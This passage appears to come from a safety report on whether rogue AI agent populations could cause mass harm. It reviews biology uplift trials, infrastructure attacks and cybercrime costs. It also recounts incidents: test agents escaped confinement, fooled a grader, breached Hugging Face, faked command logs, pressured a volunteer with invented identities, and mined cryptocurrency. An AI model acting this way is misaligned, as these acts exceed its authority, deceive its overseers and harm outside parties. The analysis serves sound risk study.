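Language models mainly supply knowledge, but a chemical or biological attack also takes materials, physical work, time and secrecy. A rogue population may have plenty of time, since new copies can replace lost ones, and it may have money if its agents are good at stealing. But it would need people to do the physical work. An attack on a power grid or a hospital's computers needs much less physical work, so the obstacles are different.

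### AI help for beginners in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models did very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people behind the largest public laboratory trial. That trial tested whether beginners could use this kind of knowledge to get results in the lab.

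In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received only safety training. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

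Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference is weak evidence, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from slight harm to more than double the success rate, although some benefit is more likely. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

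A similar estimate for the core sequence alone has an upper end of 2.35. Even at that value, a beginner's chance of finishing would rise only from 6.6% to about 15%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it. Both groups in the trial did worse than that, so the forecasters had overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much the models would help them.

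The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also found that the usual barrier was skill, more than knowledge.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than what a rogue population would face, because it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be especially difficult for agents without bodies or legal identities. But it may have been harder in another respect, because participants had to know what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. An agent directing a human helper could ask for the pictures itself and keep track of the plan, but the trial didn't test that arrangement.

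### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result is already old. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial. The company asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either its own model, Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reviewers scored each plan on 14 things a workable plan would need. Beam's group scored lower, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners material help.

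The result is reassuring, and it is relevant because a rogue population could run a model like Kimi K3. However, the trial involved no laboratory work, and with only 20 people it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reflection says it is only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

On computer-based work, by contrast, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as beginners with only the internet. They also describe an analysis that disputes the importance of hands-on skill and argues that trials like Hong's understate the risk. They themselves conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier.

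People with some university training in biology may also be more important to watch than beginners. Chan and colleagues expect them to gain more because they can ask precise questions and spot mistakes. A rogue population that hired helpers would have good reason to choose people with laboratory experience.

The best recent evidence on experts comes from the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to work on scenarios with the model's help. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission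 has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and doing calculations, and bad at judging which technical details mattered.

A model that only speeds up the making of unworkable plans isn't very dangerous. It could become dangerous fairly suddenly if the plans' feasibility scores started to rise, because it already makes planning faster.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

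Anthropic sets two thresholds for the danger from chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was somewhat uncertain about CB-2. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. thezvi agrees with the November decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. Anthropic also updated the CB-2 threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

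A model that has reached the CB-1 threshold hasn't necessarily helped anyone build anything. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to beginners, which was a reasonable precaution. Hong and colleagues then found no significant help from models of that generation.

One criterion for the highest biological and chemical risk level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is that a model could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A rogue population with that ability wouldn't need human helpers. Parts of it already exist. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory robots that assembled DNA from instructions written by an OpenAI model, and an AI-run robot that grew cells about as well as people do. Someone still has to own, stock and repair the robots. Agents might rent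 time in an automated laboratory, but its owner could check who the customers are and what they order.

Companies also control how people use their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, with stronger safeguards on the one everyone can use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that those safeguards block most biology research tasks, and that organisations must apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic also watches for misuse after release. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons development.

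A population that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would escape all of this. Keeping dangerous data out of a model's training is only a partial answer. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who restored some of a biological model's missing ability by training it further on the data its developers had left out.

Present evidence suggests, though, that losing the safeguards adds less danger than one might expect. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study used models with the safety filters switched off, so the results already apply to AI without safeguards. A rogue population would mainly gain privacy, because nobody could notice a suspicious series of questions and close the account. Its models would also keep improving. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in biology too, they should reach the level of Anthropic's September models by about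 April 2027.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-documented case of a private group that tried to kill on a huge scale. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the history of the sect's weapons programmes partly from interviews with imprisoned members, in a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan, a great deal of money, and members with university training in chemistry and biology. It owned land and buildings that outsiders rarely visited, and the police largely left it alone for years. It first tried to make biological weapons and released them several times, but as far as anyone knows they killed nobody. Members also released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring many more. The sect had built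 a factory to produce nerve gas by the tonne, but it never worked properly.

Aum's case is good evidence that money and knowledge are not enough. The group had most of what a rogue population would lack, including loyal workers who would take physical risks, and it still fell far short of what its leaders wanted. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum had serious trouble both making and spreading its weapons, so an agent that gave perfect advice on production would have solved only part of the problem.

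A rogue AI population wouldn't have some of Aum's problems. Aum's leader decided what the scientists worked on and was a poor judge of whether they were succeeding. The sect rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and it made the gas badly. A rogue AI population could abandon a failing project without embarrassing anyone, and the arrest of one helper needn't stop it. It could also pursue several projects at once, although each would need its own people and premises.

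A gas kills only the people it reaches, so the number of deaths depends on how much the attackers make and how well they spread it. A contagious disease can keep spreading after its release. None of the weapons that Aum is known to have released would have spread between people, so its failures are better evidence of how hard weapons are to make than of how many people a successful epidemic would kill. Danzig and colleagues warned against taking comfort from the case, comparing the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

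### Finding people to do the work

A population could try to get physical work done by paying people, deceiving them or finding people who share its aim. Each approach has drawbacks. Hired workers who understand the job may refuse or go to the police. Workers who don't understand it can do only tasks that look innocent, and somebody has to combine the results. Chan and colleagues consider insiders a separate danger, because employees of a legitimate laboratory can bypass its checks. An agent that blackmailed or persuaded one such employee would gain more than by hiring a dozen beginners.

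*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites experiments in which AI was more persuasive than humans. The experiments didn't test anything close to talking someone into mass murder, which is much harder than changing their opinion in a conversation.

Extremists who already want to kill many people would need no persuading. But the agents' knowledge would add little, because such a group could download the same open-weight model that the agents run on. The agents could still provide stolen money, break into suppliers' computers or do months of planning, but Aum had the money and people to manage without such help, and it failed anyway. An alliance would therefore be most dangerous with a group that had skilled people but lacked money, and few known groups fit that description.

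### Attacks on infrastructure

Agents can attack computers without human help, and some computers control things that keep people alive. The most relevant test is the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in 2026 and in 6 of 10 in a later round. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but agents can clearly complete the attack.

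No defenders took part in those runs. A real security team might notice an intruder halfway through and lock it out, and an agent that had to avoid detection would also work more slowly. According to thezvi, Anthropic still judges that Mythos 5.2 can't run complete cyber operations by itself while developing new attacks and adapting to stay inside a network.

The simulation also ends with control of an ordinary company's computers, which is far short of causing deaths. A power company usually separates its office network from the equipment that runs the grid, and that equipment varies from site to site. Engineers can often operate it by hand. In December 2015, hackers who had been inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies for months cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it manually within about six hours.

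To kill thousands, an outage would have to be much longer or much wider. Hospitals are easier to attack than power grids, and many have old computers that nobody updates. But if each attack on a hospital caused one extra death on average, the attackers would have to hit thousands of hospitals in one campaign to kill thousands of people. After the first few dozen attacks, the other hospitals would disconnect their systems or fix the flaw being exploited.

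The attackers could avoid that by breaking in quietly and striking everywhere at once, but they would keep losing access while they waited. Palisade's researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to discover an intrusion. At that rate, a population would have to break into about 70 new hospitals a day to keep access to 1,000. Each discovery would also give investigators a chance to warn other hospitals. Hospitals may be slower than average to notice intruders, which would make the task easier, as would a flaw in software that they all use.

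Better models also help defenders. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that each round of testing with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs. Mozilla can send users a fix within days, but makers of hospital equipment and industrial controls often can't, and their customers may keep the same machines for decades.

No infrastructure attack has killed many people so far, but that doesn't show that none could. The most capable hackers have worked for governments, which have to worry about retaliation. Generous and colleagues point out that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter, since it would have no territory to bomb and no leaders to arrest. It may therefore lack some of the restraint that has kept past attacks small.

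### Could AI cause human extinction?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied a much more extreme outcome than mass deaths. They asked how AI could kill every human being and whether it could succeed, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and considered three dangers.

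RAND concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. It found disease a more plausible cause of extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that a combination of germs could probably come close to killing everyone. The attackers would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but that a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

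Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions until it was too late;
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

A rogue population on stolen or rented chips would struggle with the last three. The final one is the hardest, because the agents depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run. A population that destroyed society would soon lose its own hardware. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that present systems couldn't make humanity lose control, and lists abilities that would first have to improve a great deal, including long-term planning and resisting shutdown.

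But RAND's analysis gives little reassurance about mass deaths, because a nuclear war that killed billions or an epidemic that killed 99% of people would count as survival under its definition. An agent that wanted ransom, or that accidentally caused an epidemic while pursuing something else, would not need to seek human extinction or be able to survive without people.

### Which harms need allies, persistence or frontier ability

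To make known chemical or biological weapons, rogue agents would need human allies more than a better model. Current open-weight models can already explain a good deal, and the trials suggest that a lack of explanation isn't what stops most people. Agents could overcome this obstacle more easily, without training a model of their own, if they became much better at directing skilled helpers or if automated laboratories accepted anonymous customers.

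Creating new biological weapons designed to be worse than anything in nature probably requires both frontier ability and allies. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which a new human pathogen designed by AI worked in an experiment. Attacking a well-defended power grid would probably also require a frontier model, or at least a better model than the defenders use.

Agents several months behind the frontier could attack hospitals and small utilities that don't maintain their computers, since these attacks need only persistence and the agents could keep trying for years. Such attacks could kill people, but the calculations above suggest that killing thousands in one campaign would take very wide access at the same moment, or a flaw that many organisations share and can't quickly fix. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI yet let small groups threaten a nation's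 survival, but they added that this might reflect only the technology of the time.

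## Incidents on the live internet

The laboratory experiments left out real defenders and bills. Since 2025, though, agents have repeatedly taken actions on working computers and the public internet that their owners never approved. Criminals have also begun to run agents that need little or no supervision. The table compares five cases.

| Case | Who started the agents | Whose computing power they used | Did their number grow? | How people found out |
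|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-linked coding agent (reported in 2025) | Researchers, during training | The researchers' own, partly diverted | No growth reported | A firewall flagged the traffic |
| Attack on Hugging Face (July 2026) | OpenAI, for a hacking test | OpenAI's | Yes, by recruiting agents that OpenAI had started | Hugging Face noticed the break-in |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests (July 2026) | The institute | The institute's | No, but later agents reused earlier ones' accounts | An alarm about data leaving a test machine |
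| "Skynet" attack program (summer 2026) | Criminals | Stolen from owners of exposed AI models | Unknown | It sent its instructions to a decoy |
| Automated exploit program (autumn 2026) | An unidentified attacker | Several commercial and local models | No growth reported | The attacker left a server exposed |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training agents in closed environments. Many could reach little besides an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

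On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. A security alarm went off the next day, but the staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that it could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The incident responders did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

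In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

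Most of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, who work for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. They found that tens of thousands of agents were running at once, in environments meant to keep them apart. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the new server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted messages, and by July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

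The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject strings obtained this way. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues consider that the weaker motive. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the strings without attacking Hugging Face.

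On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next afternoon, an agent ran its first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board when the attack began. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

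At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alarm about separate activity led OpenAI to investigate its systems, and a day later it found Hugging Face's stolen credentials among the agents' files.

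Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI, which owned the agents, took nine days to connect them to the attack. By then, 55 days had passed since they first reached the internet through the server. Nine days is close to the 10-day median that Air and colleagues cite for companies to notice an intruder.

### Recruitment without reproduction

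The message board gained members because agents that OpenAI had already started kept finding it. Growth slowed after the first few hours, with 53 posting agents at three hours and 76 at six, and picked up when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. When the coordinators stopped on July 12, the other agents couldn't start replacements. The agents used the outside machines they had taken over to store files, relay requests and run commands, but the models ran on OpenAI's hardware. The population depended on OpenAI to start new agents, so it couldn't have lasted if OpenAI had decided to stop.

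The incident does support part of the argument for growth, because the agents cooperated well. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and others recruited volunteers for these experiments. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, capable models withheld information for no gain. However, the group in the incident never found a general way past the grader, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful.

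OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, and agents built another within two days. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so erasing the messages did not remove the behavior. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. Even after removing every agent, a defender may still have to find everything the agents left behind.

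OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By July 23, it believed it had shut down every job using that family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still running. OpenAI had overlooked a model on its own hardware for six days, so outsiders would probably have more trouble clearing agents from thousands of other people's networks.

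The independent investigation has limits. OpenAI set its dates, and the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied mostly on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. At least 96 transcripts also contained commands whose records the agents had faked. The investigators found only fakes that were small tests, but they can't rule out better ones.

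### Tests with the internet left open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated attack 122 times using seven models. It had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out to get online, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

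In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a real volunteer to approve the code, but he or she refused. Agents also sent malicious files to people they had never dealt with. The institute found no resulting harm, though it says that often depended on people being vigilant.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. As at OpenAI, one agent's work could help the next without anything having to keep running.

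The institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had started three days earlier, but nobody was watching the runs themselves, so it went unnoticed until general network monitoring caught it.

The institute accepts some of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. The institute can't yet say when, or to what extent, the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

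### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers trained ROME, an experimental coding agent, on Alibaba Cloud servers. TechRadar's *This AI model wasn’t told to mine crypto* identifies them as working with Alibaba. When Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. The alerts kept returning, so the researchers compared their times with the agent's logs and found that the agent was causing the traffic. It had opened a connection to an outside machine and was using some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither.

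Mining turns computing power into money, and earning money is the first of the four abilities in METR's definition of autonomous replication. But mining on a GPU generally earns much less than the chip costs to rent, so an agent paying for its own chips would lose money. ROME could mine only because the researchers were paying for the chips. They described the behaviour as a side effect of training, and later assembled training data meant to make the agent safer.

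### Criminals who run agents on other people's models

In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. That summer, an attack program sent the decoy a full set of instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The program looks for models left unprotected, or accesses models with stolen API keys, and uses them to plan its attacks. In a mode its makers named "Skynet", it can take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It is meant to find new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

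TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that each break-in could pay for the next. Of all these cases, this design comes closest to a population that sustains itself. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy never carried out the criminals' instructions, so the instructions show what the criminals wanted, not what the program achieved. The decoy's 127,000 requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were scans for open models or attempts to use stolen keys, which many attackers make. TechRadar nevertheless treats the requests as a sign that the campaign is active. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* reports that the researchers have no evidence of large real attacks with the program.

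The operators also appear to have stayed in control. Mining software on a hijacked machine would earn them money but wouldn't add another agent. Nobody has said how many victims there were or whether anything has stopped the program.

Such programs have many models to choose from. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) cites a count of 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries that run Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. About half could take actions as well as write text. A population that used these models would not have to install its own, the step at which most of the agents in Palisade's tests failed. It would still depend on owners not setting a password, and many of the servers may host models too weak to direct an attack.

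Google's security teams have published some of the few real figures on how long stolen access lasts. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), thieves using other companies' AI accounts sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in one day, and in the worst cases $1 million before anyone stopped them. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so $1 million would pay for almost 12,000 attempts.

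In one case, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the stolen credentials stopped working. If that is typical, each agent needs its own stolen key, and each successful theft adds one agent, then population growth depends heavily on how quickly agents can steal keys. If an attempt takes an hour, the population loses about 4% of its agents during each attempt and grows if more than one attempt in 24 succeeds. If an attempt takes two days, the population can't grow at all. One case is too few to estimate the loss rate.

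Google also found a program that studies new software patches, writes attacks on the flaws they fix, and launches those attacks without human involvement. The attacker had left its server open to the internet. Comments in one of the program's files described the work as a pilot, and the program was still working for the attacker. Google expects such tools to become harder to detect, but says the attack frameworks criminals use now are built for speed rather than stealth and leave traces.

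### Whether "rogue" is the right word

People disagree about what to call these agents. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes both sides. It appeared soon after Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that OpenAI's agents did exactly what they were trained to do, under extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack on Hugging Face negligence. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by DataCentreNews UK, similarly attributes what happened in the British tests to agents pursuing a goal.

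OpenAI's report supports much of Misra's explanation. Training had rewarded agents for using tools they weren't supposed to use, and staff had let a test continue after an alarm. The explanation is less complete for what happened outside OpenAI, because the agents also broke into another company's production systems using previously unknown flaws.

Hugging Face went to the police about the attack on it before anyone there knew that OpenAI was involved. This makes it hard to believe that the attack was a stunt to advertise powerful models, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this of the incidents.

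Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, is more worried about where the agents might run next. To finish its task, an agent could arrange to run on an outside company's chips. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for the chips might not know it was there. It could spread by hacking more machines or by getting money such as Bitcoin.

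John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this unrealistic for now because the best models need massive data centres just to run. He says he would worry more if there were evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues provide some such evidence, though only on machines without defenders. His point about hardware is weaker for a single copy, which needs less hardware than a company serving millions of customers.

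Misra could be right about the cause and Aguirre about the danger, because an agent pursuing only a high test score would be as hard to switch off on somebody else's hardware as one pursuing power. Still, no case in the table fits this report's definition of a rogue population. A headline that calls the Skynet program rogue overstates its independence, since criminals were giving it orders.

### What the public record leaves out

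There is no known documented case of an AI population sustaining itself after its operators lost control of it. Sharma (2026) similarly noted in *From chatbots to hackers* that, as of September, most of the year's incidents had happened during tests and none had involved AI systems independently launching attacks in the wild. Google found in November that criminals' agents can now carry out attacks alone, but the criminals still had a reason to keep control of them. The conclusion that no AI population has outlasted its operators' control is provisional, because a case could have stayed private or received little attention.

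The record is fairly good evidence that agents can find unknown flaws, work together in large groups and break into a technology company's production systems. The agents that OpenAI and the British institute were testing took forbidden routes for the same reason, to finish difficult tasks. OpenAI found that its normal product settings could make such attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, but that is reassuring only about agents that run with those settings.

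It is much less clear how often this happens. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and initially found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations, or about one run in 47,000. The British institute's figure of one in 12 isn't comparable, because it included milder actions and the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic found its cases only by going back through old runs, so companies that haven't searched their records can't know how many they missed. The Decoder reports METR's view that outsiders need deep access to establish why agents misbehaved and whether they would have done worse.

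The known agents drew attention by crashing a server, breaking into a company, harassing a volunteer or contacting a decoy. A population that paid its bills and harmed nobody would do none of this. Ten copies, each running on two rented H100 chips, would cost between about $440,000 and $700,000 a year, an ordinary amount for a cloud customer. A population with 10,000 chips would be much harder to hide. The absence of reports is decent evidence against a large rogue population today but weak evidence against a small, quiet one.

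## The continuing cost of a population that persists

If the nuisance view is right, a rogue population stays on the internet for years without growing past some limit, and it costs people money every year. Theft is only part of that cost. In ordinary online crime, most of the cost comes from clean-up, lost trust and protection.

### How economists divide the cost

In 2012, after critics accused earlier studies of hype, Britain's Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers what cybercrime really costs. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, separated four amounts:

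- Criminal revenue is what the offenders take in, before their expenses.
- Direct losses fall on the victims. They include stolen money, time spent resetting accounts, and distress.
- Indirect losses fall on society whether or not a particular attack succeeds. For example, some people avoid online banking because they fear fraud.
- Defence costs include spam filters, antivirus software and police work, and also the inconvenience these cause, such as a filter hiding an important message.

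The cost to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Criminal revenue isn't added because the victims' direct losses already include it.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a follow-up by much of the same team, found that tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and crimes that exist only because of computers tens of cents. Defending against the botnets and other tools that online criminals share cost each citizen tens of dollars. In 2012 the team had estimated that the indirect and defence costs of the newer frauds, such as fake antivirus software, were at least ten times what the criminals earned. A rogue population that lived on such crimes could earn little and still cost society a lot.

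### Why the harm is larger than the gain

Spam is the best-studied example. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of cost for each dollar earned. The worldwide ratio must be higher, because this one excludes costs outside the United States. In an earlier draft, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the ratio at three times that of car theft.

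Spam almost always fails, but the failed messages still impose costs. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary by a journal editor, describes researchers who took over part of a botnet and altered 345 million of its pharmacy adverts. Filters blocked three quarters of them, and the 82 million that got through led to 28 attempted purchases. The rest earned nothing but still used storage, filtering or somebody's attention. Spammers can afford this because the owners of the hijacked computers pay for the machines. AI agents that send millions of scam messages or try millions of passwords would have the same effect.

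Defence also has to cover everyone, not just the eventual victims. Anderson and colleagues report that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. A third of $1 billion, matching the botnet's share of spam, is over $120 for every dollar it earned.

Weak policing adds to the cost. Online criminals and their victims usually live in different countries, so local police have little reason to act, and companies build defences instead. "Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) and its 2019 follow-up both recommended that countries spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. This is good advice for ordinary cybercrime, but a rogue population has no owner to jail. Police could still arrest people who knowingly sell it hardware or launder its money.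 Rao and Reiley's proposal to put pressure on the few financial institutions that process spam sales would also work against agents, unless the agents were paid in cryptocurrency.

Clean-up is also harder to finish. In March 2011, Microsoft and its partners seized the computers that controlled Rustock, then the largest known botnet, and global spam fell by a third. A population whose agents run their own models has no such computers to seize. Even ordinary botnets are cheap to rebuild. At the average price Anderson and colleagues assume for having malware installed, $50 per thousand computers, an owner could replace 20,000 lost machines for $1,000.

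### What the official loss figures count

The latest American figures mostly measure direct losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses victims reported to the bureau's complaint centre at $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud made up 85% of the total. Victims attributed $893 million to crimes involving AI, $32 million to ransomware and $14 million to botnets.

The botnet figure is small partly because criminals mainly use botnets to commit other crimes, whose losses are recorded under other categories. The FBI calls its ransomware figure artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and because some victims don't report their losses.

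Many victims never complain to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate of the true total by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. That total is 7.1 times the FBI's, and the group's estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also 7.1 times the FBI's. The group therefore seems to have multiplied every FBI figure by the same number, which would be right only if victims were equally likely to report every type of crime. Larger estimates are even less reliable. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* cites one firm's estimate of $1 trillion for 2019 and another's forecast of $6 trillion a year by 2021, and describes the subject as one of much speculation.

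### An illustration with 10,000 rented chips

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose a population rents 10,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour. The rent is

10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175 million a year,

and the population has to earn at least that much to keep running. Recent H100 rents of $2.50 to $4 would raise this and the costs below by 25% to 100%. If each agent needs two chips, there are 5,000 agents and each must bring in about $96 a day.

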